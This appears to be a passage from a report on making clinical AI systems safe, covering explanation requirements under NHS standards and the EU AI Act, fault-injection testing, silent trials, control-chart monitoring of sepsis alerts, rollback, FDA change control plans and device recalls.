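Workshop participants wanted clinicians to see a short summary first and open the details if they chose. They also wanted the system to show what it had left out. This would help a cancer team considering a recommendation based only on a patient's record, which may not mention that she lives alone or would refuse chemotherapy. These are workshop findings, not formal MHRA policy.

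OncoFlow's software suggests treatments for cancer teams to discuss. It retrieves relevant passages from treatment guidelines and bases its suggestions on them, so a doctor can check that a passage exists and applies to her patient. In the company's survey of 16 clinicians, three-quarters considered it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one would accept a recommendation without supporting reasons.

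The survey shows what clinicians want, but the eye-tracking study suggests they may not use it. Another Airlock project, SmartGuideline, uses official guidance to answer doctors' questions. The project asked 19 trainee general practitioners about its answers but could not establish how much explanation clinicians need to trust such a system. It suggested that the amount varies from person to person. A second phase of the Airlock, with seven participants, ended in March 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

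In England, the NHS clinical risk standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, do not specify what evidence a manufacturer or hospital should provide about a model's reasoning. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filling this gap with five checkpoints that use the documents the standards already require.

| Stage | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Which inputs matter most overall, and signs of bias |
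| Validation | Whether the reasons in individual cases fit clinical knowledge |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Risk control | A record of how the findings support the safety argument |
| After release | Whether the explanations change over time |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with an invented sepsis warning system. SHAP shows that the system gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so it could miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team records this as a hazard, retrains the model and checks it again. In this example, the explanation leads directly to action by people with the time and authority to take it.

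The validation stage is less convincing. In the example, the team uses LIME to confirm that individual predictions fit expected physiology, but the model's wrong prediction for the heart attack patient, made with 97% confidence, would pass that check. Gigiu accepts that explanations can only corroborate other evidence, so a safety officer should treat a sensible explanation as a reason to continue testing, not as proof that the prediction is correct. The framework is one researcher's proposal, and the NHS has not adopted it.

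### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer could therefore comply without giving a reason for every dose. Article 13 covers most AI medical devices, but the EU has postponed it for them until August 2028.

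Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most AI medical devices are high-risk because of Annex I. This is narrower than the description by Schopp and colleagues, who say the Act requires meaningful explanations for high-risk AI in decisions about individuals. A patient who received a wrong dose from an AI-controlled vasopressor pump would normally have no claim under Article 86, although data protection law might entitle her to some information.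 A patient might have a claim under Article 86 if a triage tool listed in Annex III sent her to the back of an emergency queue.

Even where Article 86 applies, the patient gets an explanation only after the decision. The explanation can lead to a complaint, a review or a change in the hospital's rules, but it cannot stop the decision from harming her in the first place.

### When to require an explanation

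A hospital or regulator should require an explanation when a specific person can use it to take a specific action in time. For example, an explanation qualifies if a nurse can use it to check the pressure sensor before the pump changes its rate. Helping clinicians understand the system better is not enough of a reason, because it doesn't specify what they would do.

The rule also determines what form the explanation should take. Clinicians in the MHRA expert group found LIME charts slow to interpret, although the data scientists had thought them simple. A nurse with 30 seconds before the dose changes needs the reading that drove the recommendation and a warning if another sensor disagrees. A developer with three weeks before release can and should study the full charts for thousands of patients, because a suspicious input is easiest to remove at that stage. In the heart attack study, for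 example, a history of "angina heart attack" multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 53 in the logistic regression. With an effect that large, a developer should check whether the input partly records the event the model is supposed to predict.

When a closed-loop insulin pump acts while its user is asleep, nobody can read an explanation in time to prevent the next dose. The user's safety overnight depends on the delivery cap and the low-glucose cut-off. The manufacturer should still keep the data an investigator would need in the morning.

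## Testing the controls before clinical use

A low-glucose cut-off that protects someone while she sleeps has to work the first time she needs it. Developers usually test a medical AI system by measuring how often its answers are right, but this does not test the cut-off. The controls have to be tested separately, and each step of that testing has its own measures.

| Step | What the team measures |
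|---|---|
| Feed in deliberate faults | Share of faults detected, false stops, time to safe state |
| Rehearse with clinicians | Share of faults that staff notice, time to safe state including the walk to the bed, success of the fallback |
| Run silently on live patients | Missing inputs, failed or late outputs, how often each control would have acted |
| Release in stages | Unsafe outputs that reach patients, overrides, real uses of the fallback |

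### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a team tests a dosing model on 10,000 old records. Someone has removed the records with broken sensors, and no nurse presses the hold button in the rest. The model may score very well, but the team still won't know what the pump does when the pressure signal disappears or a nurse presses hold.

A serious fault can also leave an accuracy score almost unchanged. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, trained three models to predict heart disease, then retrained them with every resting blood pressure turned negative, so that 130 became −130. The area under the curve changed by at most 0.007, and for one model not at all. A simple filter for impossible values rejected the records of all 61 test patients.

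The score hardly moved because the sign was wrong in both the training and test data, so the models learned the reversed scale. A hospital that later supplied ordinary positive readings would get predictions from the wrong end of that scale. This was a small pilot with one planted fault. Its abstract also describes the result as a shift of 31 to 67 percentage points in another test's failure rate, but the filter had left that test with no patients to run on.

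Metamorphic testing is still useful for controls. The tester changes one input and checks that the output moves in the right direction, without needing to know the correct answer. For a vasopressor model, the tester could lower the recorded blood pressure by 10 mmHg and check that the recommended dose does not fall. In the pilot, all three heart models had an area under the curve of at least 0.849. Yet when Wu and colleagues increased a patient's ST depression, a sign of strain on an electrocardiogram, the predicted risk fell in 77% to 87% of cases. This odd result may come from a mistake in the data, such as reversed labels, which a developer would also want to know about.

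*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that models with similar benchmark scores responded very differently to missing inputs and changes of format. It averages the results of five stress tests into a single score between 0 and 1. A model that scores 1 on four tests and 0 on the fifth would average 0.8, so a hospital should ask for the result of each test.

### Feeding in deliberate faults

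In fault injection, engineers deliberately put an error into the system and watch how it responds. They take the first list of faults from the hazard analysis. For the vasopressor system, part of that list might look like this.

| Fault | Response that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Lactate result missing | The system asks for it and recommends nothing |
| Weight entered in pounds | A comparison with the last recorded weight holds the dose |
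| Dose sent in milligrams, not micrograms | The cap blocks it |
| Pressure signal lost | The pump keeps the last confirmed rate and an alarm sounds |
| Pressure sensor raised by 30 cm, so that it reads about 22 mmHg too low | A comparison with the arm cuff triggers a warning |
| Hold button pressed during a software update | The pump keeps the last confirmed rate |

For an image reader, the list could include corrupted files, cropped scans and images from an unfamiliar scanner.

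The hold-button test checks for what ISO/IEC call an out of control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions. The causes they list include lost communication and a shortage of computing resources, so engineers should cut the network, overload the processor, and then press hold.

Tests should measure both how often the system detects faults and how well it responds to them. Suppose a team injects 300 different faults and the system detects 285. The pump reaches its safe state in time in 276 of those cases, and in 270 of them the fallback then keeps a simulated patient's pressure within range for an hour. Detection is 95%, but the whole control worked in only 90% of the tests. The team should also report the longest times to reach the safe state, because the average can be 20 seconds even when a few cases took seven minutes.

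Counting false stops requires long test runs without faults. If the system stops wrongly once every 50 hours and a real fault occurs once every 1,000 hours, staff will respond to 20 false stops for every real fault.

Stopping the system is not always safe. *KnowSafe* (2023), a paper on automated insulin delivery, points out that shutting off the pump as a fail-safe interrupts the patient's regular treatment. The test therefore has to continue after the stop to track the patient's glucose.

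In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) planted faults in two insulin controllers and tested a separate safety monitor on simulated patients. The monitor reads the glucose values and pump commands, and replaces any command that it predicts will cause a hazard. Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately the monitor predicted hazards, how early it reacted and how often the patient recovered. It predicted hazards better than the alternatives they tried but mitigated only 54% of them, which its prediction accuracy alone would not have shown. They also assumed that the sensor readings were correct, so the 54% does not cover cases where the readings are wrong, such as when a patient sleeps on her sensor.

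Testers tend to choose faults that are easy to create. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) criticises the usual benchmarks for deleting values at random, because real gaps in data mostly follow a pattern. For example, doctors order lactate tests for patients who look ill, so patients without a result often looked well. Deleting lactate results at random doesn't reproduce this pattern.

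*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) similarly argues that rotating a scan or changing its brightness does not imitate the effect of a new scanner. It uses a generative model to simulate how the same patient's image would look from a different scanner. This is more realistic, but the simulation can only include scanner effects that the generative model has learned.

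Real mistakes are another good source of tests. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, reports several in its own software, none of which produced an error message. Two laboratory values came from the wrong source, and the software filled in missing values differently in training and in use. This inconsistency alone changed the area under the curve by 0.13 in one dataset.

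### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Suppose engineers send the pump 300 excessive doses and the cap blocks every one. If the cap really fails at a rate p, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the failure rate were above about 1%, 300 tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. After 300 tests without a failure, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation, giving an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure.

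| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then repair the cap, they have a new version, and the earlier successes don't count as tests of it.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the faults that will occur in use. Sending the same dose of 1.0 to the same pump 300 times reveals little more than sending it once, because simple software does the same thing each time. The engineers would learn more by varying the dose, the units, the timing and the state of the network. Even then, the 1% limit only applies to the kinds of fault they thought to test.

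### Rehearsals with clinicians

In the intensive care simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but the doses were extreme and the doctors had no other patients. A hospital can run a harder test before using a system. It might give a nurse two simulated patients at the end of a night shift, let the system make sensible recommendations for an hour, and then lift the pressure sensor on one of the beds.

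Observers would record whether the nurse noticed the fault, how long the pump took to reach a safe state, and whether she then kept the blood pressure in range by hand. They should also count how often she stopped a correct recommendation, because a nurse who stopped every recommendation would also catch every fault.

The hospital can test an explanation in the same way. It could show half of the nurses "Arterial pressure 50, down from 78 two minutes ago" next to the dose, and show the others only the dose. If the first group finds the sensor problem more often or sooner, the explanation is helping. If the explanation makes no difference, the hospital shouldn't list it as a safeguard.

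Rehearsals include too few trials to prove that failures are rare. If 20 nurses each handle one fault correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 15%, by the rule of three. Rehearsals are better at revealing practical problems, such as an alarm that nobody can hear from the next room, or a manual protocol that depends on a dose calculator inside the software that has just stopped. Even one nurse running into such a problem is reason enough to fix it.

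### Silent trials on live patients

In a silent trial, or shadow trial, a fixed version of the system runs on current patients' data while clinicians treat those patients without seeing its output. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe in *STEP* what can go wrong even when the model is good. The system may fail to find eligible patients, an image may be unavailable, the computation may crash, or the result may arrive too late to use.

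Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a serious fault. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The figures below are for the version that used images alone.

| Test | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
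|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the image format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. A team that looked only at sensitivity would have seen a perfect score. Kwong and colleagues first suspected that differences in the new patients had caused the failure, because these patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model only raised the area under the curve from 0.50 to 0.51.

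The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, most of the performance returned. Specificity stayed low until the team retrained the model on the newer patients, so the format was not the only problem. Still, a rule that rejects unfamiliar file formats could have blocked the PNG images from the start.

More recent silent trials have found smaller problems. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes software that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. The software ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025 and did worse than it had on old records. Its severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the notes.

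*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, a study at an NHS trust, compared a basic model with a fuller one that also used patients' assessments from before surgery. The fuller model's performance fell more than the basic model's on live data. Much of the extra information was missing at the time of prediction and seems to have been added to the records later. A control that withholds predictions when data are missing would have stopped the fuller model constantly, and testing on the old records would not have shown this.

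The length of a silent trial also matters because a model's performance can decline over time. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 and grouped the results by month, which can reveal a decline that a single average would hide.

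A hospital can also use a silent trial to set a limit. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of a commercial system on 13,802 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The system can detect 124 findings, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue.

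| Findings that trigger priority | Share of known cancers flagged | Share of all X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

They chose the 32 findings because using 41 would have moved about 2,250 more of the 13,802 X-rays forward to reach an estimated two more cancers. It would also have given 38% of patients priority, too many for prioritisation to be very useful.

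The cancer figures are probably optimistic. They come from a separate group of 1,282 patients whose X-rays had already looked abnormal to a radiologist, and Bramley and colleagues chose the 32 findings using the same data they then reported results on. They also didn't follow up the 13,802 patients, and assumed that 1% of them had a detectable cancer. Two of the researchers worked for the companies that supplied the technology. The number of X-rays that would move up the queue doesn't depend on these assumptions, and it is the figure a department needs to plan its staffing.

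A silent trial cannot test an override, because clinicians do not see the model's recommendations. It is also a limited test of a dosing system. If the model recommends 0.3 and the doctor gives 0.1, the next blood pressure reflects the doctor's dose, so the trial cannot show how the patient would have responded to a whole sequence of the model's doses. The team can still record each time a cap or deferral rule would have acted, and use those records to estimate false stops in real patients.

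A review cited by Campanella and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review also found huge variation in methods and measures, and a lack of clear guidelines. A manufacturer's statement that its product has been through a silent trial therefore means little by itself. A hospital should ask how many eligible patients the system did not process, and which ones. If it processed 900 of 1,000 X-rays and the other 100 came from portable machines, the results leave out many of the patients who were too ill to travel to the X-ray room.

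### Adding up the remaining risk

These steps let the team estimate how many unsafe outputs each control catches. The residual risk comes from the unsafe outputs that every control misses. Suppose the vasopressor system makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 of them (2%) are unsafe.

| Control | Share caught | Unsafe recommendations left |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks and deferral | 60% | 80 |
| Output limits | 70% | 24 |
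| Clinicians | 83% | 4 |

The full calculation is 200 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.17 = 4.08. It treats the controls as independent, so a recommendation that gets past the first two is no harder for a clinician to catch than any other. That is unlikely, because the output limits remove the absurd doses and leave the plausible ones. If clinicians catch only 40% of the 24 that remain, about 14 get through (24 × 0.6).

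A unit with 12 patients and one recommendation per patient per hour would reach 10,000 recommendations in about five weeks. Whether 14 unsafe doses in that time are acceptable depends on how much harm each does, but a hospital that accepted the risk on the basis of four unsafe doses should reconsider.

The estimate rises when one cause defeats several controls at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose 20 of the 200 unsafe recommendations come from a badly placed pressure sensor. The input check accepts the reading as plausible, the output limit uses the same reading, and the nurse sees it on the monitor. If all 20 get through and the controls work at their original rates on the other 180, about 24 unsafe recommendations reach patients instead of four.

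Controls can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the model. A network failure can silence the alarm and freeze the screen at the same time, and a shortage of nurses can delay both deferred cases and overrides.

The team should send the same unsafe cases through all the controls in order, starting with the fault at its source, and count how many get past the last control. Testing each control on its own list of faults will not reveal whether a single fault can defeat them all. If a sensor fault does, checking the sensor against the arm cuff will help more than a stricter cap that relies on the same sensor.

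### Releasing in stages

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends following a silent phase with a small pilot and then a study of the effect on patients. The pilot examines how staff handle failures and why they override the system. The review also recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside limits that the team set in advance. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* similarly proposes deciding explicitly after each stage whether to expand, revise or stop.

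For the vasopressor system, the first stage might cover 300 recommendations at two beds during the day, with a nurse confirming each one. Night shifts could come next, then more beds, and finally automatic adjustment. Each stage changes something that could make a control fail, so success during the day is weak evidence that the controls will work at night.

The team also needs a stopping rule. It could stop at the first or the second unsafe dose that gets past the controls. The table gives the probability that each rule stops the release within 300 recommendations.

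| True rate of unsafe doses | Stop at the first | Stop at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 80% |

If the hospital considers one unsafe dose in 1,000 acceptable and one in 100 dangerous, stopping at the first unsafe dose interrupts an acceptable system about a quarter of the time. Waiting for the second lets a dangerous system continue about one time in five. For a drug that can cause a stroke, the first rule seems better, because an unnecessary pause means only some delay and an investigation. Whichever rule the team chooses, it should write it down before the release, because someone can always find a reason to treat the first unsafe dose as an exception.

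Small stages also limit what a good result can prove. The first stage of Utah's prescription pilot covers 250 patients. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000. Teams can learn faster by also counting the unsafe recommendations that clinicians catch, because these are more common than the ones that reach patients.

### A safety case for one control

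A safety case sets out why a team believes a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Greater Manchester used its silent trial to help prepare the safety case that the NHS standard DCB0160 requires of hospitals. A safety case for the vasopressor system's limit on dose increases might read as follows, again with invented details.

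- Claim: when the AI requests a rate more than 0.05 above the last one a clinician confirmed, the pump delivers it without confirmation less than once in 1,000 requests.
- Argument: every command from the AI passes through a separate limiter, which holds its own record of the last confirmed rate. If the limiter fails, the pump stays at that rate.
- Evidence: engineers sent 3,000 varied requests above the limit, including wrong units, lost signals and restarts, and the pump delivered none of them. They inspected the connections and found no other route from the AI to the pump. They also switched off the limiter 300 times, and the pump kept its rate every time.

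The 3,000 tests support the figure in the claim by the rule of three. The 300 tests with a failed limiter provide weaker evidence, since they show only that the pump's chance of failing to hold its rate is below about 1%. That may be enough if the limiter rarely fails.

A reviewer should look for ways a patient could be harmed even if the claim is true. Here, a nurse could confirm a bad dose without reading it, so the hospital needs a separate claim about confirmation, with evidence from rehearsals. The limit could also delay a dose increase that a patient urgently needs, so the hospital needs to measure how long confirmation takes.

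The reviewer should examine the argument as closely as the test results. If a software update later gives the AI a second route to the pump, all 3,000 results will still be accurate, but they will no longer support the claim.

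## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing a system in use

Earlier safety tests can become irrelevant after a software update or a change that the manufacturer knows nothing about, such as a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients. The hospital therefore has to keep checking the system after release and needs a way to change or withdraw it when the checks reveal a problem.

### Which signals arrive first

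Suppose a hospital with 400 inpatients uses an AI model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis daily and alerts a nurse when the risk is high. The hospital could monitor six signals (the figures are invented).

| Signal | How soon it arrives | A change worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes | 30% of patients have no lactate result, up from 10% |
| Outputs | The same day | 9% of patients trigger an alert, up from 5% |
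| Abstentions | The same day | The model declines to score twice as many patients as usual |
| Overrides | Days | Nurses dismiss 80% of alerts, up from 60% |
| Confirmed errors | Days to weeks | A review of records finds several patients with sepsis and no alert |
| Patient outcomes | Weeks to years | More patients die of sepsis |

The earliest signals are the hardest to interpret. Missing lactate results may mean that the laboratory's data connection has failed, or only that doctors are ordering fewer tests. A rise in deaths is much stronger evidence of a problem, but it appears only after patients have died.

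A system needs monitoring even if each input is screened. After the laboratory changes its machine, every lactate result may look plausible while the average is 20% higher than the month before. Staff will notice this only if they compare results across many patients.

It can take years to learn patients' outcomes. In the English test of CoDoC, the rule that divides mammograms between an AI and human readers, the researchers counted cancers that biopsies confirmed within 39 months. A screening centre that relied on outcomes alone could use a failing model for three years before it had a full count. The centre can get an earlier estimate by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the mammograms that the AI cleared, but cancer is so rare in screening that a few hundred images may contain only one or two cancers.

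### When successful treatment makes a model look wrong

Suppose 100 patients trigger a sepsis alert in one month. The model accurately estimates each patient's risk of septic shock at 40%, and 40 of them would develop it without prompt treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts, and early antibiotics prevent shock in 20 of those 40. The records show 20 cases of shock among 100 alerts, so the model seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

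Acting on that conclusion could be dangerous. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to predict a 20% risk for similar patients. That is below the alert threshold of 30%, so the nurses will get no alert, the antibiotics will come later, and as many as 40 patients in 100 could again go into shock.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of treatment disrupting a model's predictions. Statins, which lower cholesterol, make models of heart disease risk poorly calibrated. An alert can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order more tests and record sepsis in a borderline patient, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction.

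The hospital should record what staff did after each alert and how soon. Comparing patients who had the same predicted risk but were treated at different times may help, although doctors usually treat the sickest first, which biases the comparison. Withholding a random share of the alerts would give a clearer answer, but that is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives.

### A control chart for alerts

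A control chart compares a figure, such as the daily alert rate, with limits based on its usual variation. If the usual rate is 5%, about 20 of the 400 patients trigger an alert each day. Chance alone will produce 15 alerts on some days and 26 on others. The standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. Three standard deviations above 5% gives an upper limit of about 8.3%, so 33 alerts are within the limit and 34 are not. The lower limit is about 1.7%. A day with six alerts or fewer also needs a check, because a broken data connection can stop alerts from reaching the ward.

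The chart reveals large changes quickly and small ones slowly.

| True alert rate | Chance of crossing the upper limit on any one day |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.2%, or about once in 16 months |
| 7% | 14%, or about once a week |
| 10% | 86%, so usually on the first day |

These figures treat each patient as a new case every day. But the same patient may trigger alerts for a week, and weekends differ from weekdays, so the hospital should check the limits against several months of its own data.

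One false alarm in 16 months takes up little staff time. But a hospital with 20 such charts would get one about every 24 days, and a hospital that monitors ten models with 20 charts each would get one every two or three days. If each false alarm takes an analyst half a day and a doctor an hour, staff will soon start to dismiss alarms. Wider limits would reduce the number of false alarms but delay the detection of real problems.

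Crossing a limit shows that something has probably changed, without showing what changed or whether it is harming anyone. The hospital could respond as follows:

1. Within an hour, the IT staff on duty check whether the data are arriving in the right units and whether anyone has updated any software.
2. The same day, a doctor reviews 20 patients with alerts and 20 without. The second group may include missed cases of sepsis.
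3. The clinical safety officer decides whether to keep the alerts, change the threshold or pause them. At night, the senior doctor on duty can pause them.
4. If nobody has found the cause by the next day, the alerts stop unless the officer records a reason to keep them.

An AI-controlled vasopressor pump needs a faster response, such as requiring a nurse to confirm every dose from the moment the chart crosses its limit.

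Explanations can help an analyst find the cause. If temperature contributes far more to this week's alerts than to last month's, the analyst knows to investigate temperature first.

The chart doesn't show whether the model alerts for the right patients. If it alerts for the wrong 5%, the alert rate is still normal, so the hospital needs to review individual cases even when every chart is within its limits.

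### The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. Finlayson and colleagues present the case as an extreme example of dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because the data it receives differ from the data its developers used. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

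Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that nurses had complained of too many alerts, and that the hospital acted between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. They counted the same model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, and aligned the counts by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
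|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Sixth | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A control chart might have given an earlier warning. For a hospital with 400 patients and a usual alert rate of 9%, the upper limit is about 13.3%. If such a hospital had followed the average in the table, it would have crossed its limit in the third week, roughly a week before Michigan stopped its alerts. (Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average.)

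It is less clear that the model had become inaccurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. Even if the alerts were correct, nurses had more of them to handle, and the hospital's usual response to sepsis assumed a bacterial infection. Stopping the alerts was reasonable either way, provided that staff had another way to find patients who were getting worse.

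The hospital had a committee with the authority to act, which University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* identifies as the Clinical Intelligence Committee. Its chair, Karandeep Singh, helped write both accounts, but in one the hospital decommissioned the model and in the other it paused the alerts. A pause implies that somebody has decided what must happen before the alerts return.

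Most dataset shift is less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues divide its causes into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. A more sensitive blood test for heart damage can change what a detectable result means. A city hospital that takes over rural practices will see different patients, and a new payment rule can lead doctors to record sepsis more often.

A model can also learn to rely on doctors' habits. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that treats an order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If the hospital starts testing more patients routinely, an order is no longer much of a warning, and the model performs worse even though every test result is correct. Nurses and doctors may know about such a change before the committee does. Finlayson and colleagues therefore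 recommend making concerns easy to report and telling those who report them what happened next.

Slow changes are harder to catch. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. The increase in false alarms averages less than one per 100 patients each year. If the hospital recalculates its "usual" alert rate every January, the rate may never cross the chart's limit, so the team should also compare each year's rate with the rate at release.

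### Versions and rollback

When a hospital finds a fault, it needs to know exactly which software produced each output so that it can identify the patients who received a recommendation from the faulty version. Recording the version of the trained model isn't enough, because a new alert threshold, unit conversion or image format can change the output just as much. The manufacturer should give each combination of model and settings a version number, and the system should store that number with every output.

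Rollback means returning to an earlier version. It works when an update caused the fault and the earlier version still runs. It would not have helped at Michigan, where the patients had changed. Rollback can fail even when an update caused the fault. If the hospital's record system started storing lactate under a new code in the same week, the old model would look for the old code and treat every patient as untested. Engineers should rehearse and time a rollback before each update.

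Returning to the earlier version also brings back the faults that the update had corrected. If version 5 misses collapsed lungs and version 4 often missed rib fractures, a department that returns to version 4 needs to tell its radiologists to watch for fractures again.

### What FDA lets a manufacturer plan in advance

Many manufacturers freeze the model at release instead of updating it. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, attribute this to the cost of going back to the regulator. A frozen model is easier to test, but it cannot adapt when patients or equipment change.

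In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to FDA before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review specific future changes together with the original device. The recommendations are non-binding, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the plan three parts, which the version that FDA issued in August 2025 keeps:

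- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve
- a protocol for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with those risks

Suppose a manufacturer has an AI system that reads chest X-rays and plans to retrain it on images from two new scanners. The plan might require an overall sensitivity of at least 92%, with no fall of more than 1 percentage point in any age group. If the retrained version reaches 93% overall but its sensitivity falls by 3 points in patients over 80, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

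| May fit within an approved plan | Usually needs a new review |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients | A new intended use |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | A planned change that fails its tests |
| Tailoring the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers | A change to the plan itself |

Departing from the plan has legal consequences. FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which bars it from interstate commerce.

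FDA is also willing to consider plans for software that updates itself or develops differently at each hospital, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. Local versions make monitoring harder, because an error at one hospital may not exist at the next. FDA also recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. A hospital needs that notice to interpret its control charts, because if the number of alerts jumps on the day of an update, the update is the first thing to check.

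These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one. One manufacturer has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the protocol required a check that it was no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

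The European Union has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in the first one. A proposed reform would also add change control plans to EU medical device law. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which in 2019 could have included a new scanner but hardly COVID-19.

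### Recalls of AI devices

When a fault affects every hospital that uses a device, the manufacturer may recall it. A recall can mean removing the device or correcting it, so hospitals may keep using a recalled device after a software repair. Manufacturers normally issue recalls voluntarily, as Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

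Two other studies counted how many AI devices on the American market had been recalled: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
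|---|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 | 878 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) | Not reported |
| Recalls | 182 | Not reported | 162 |
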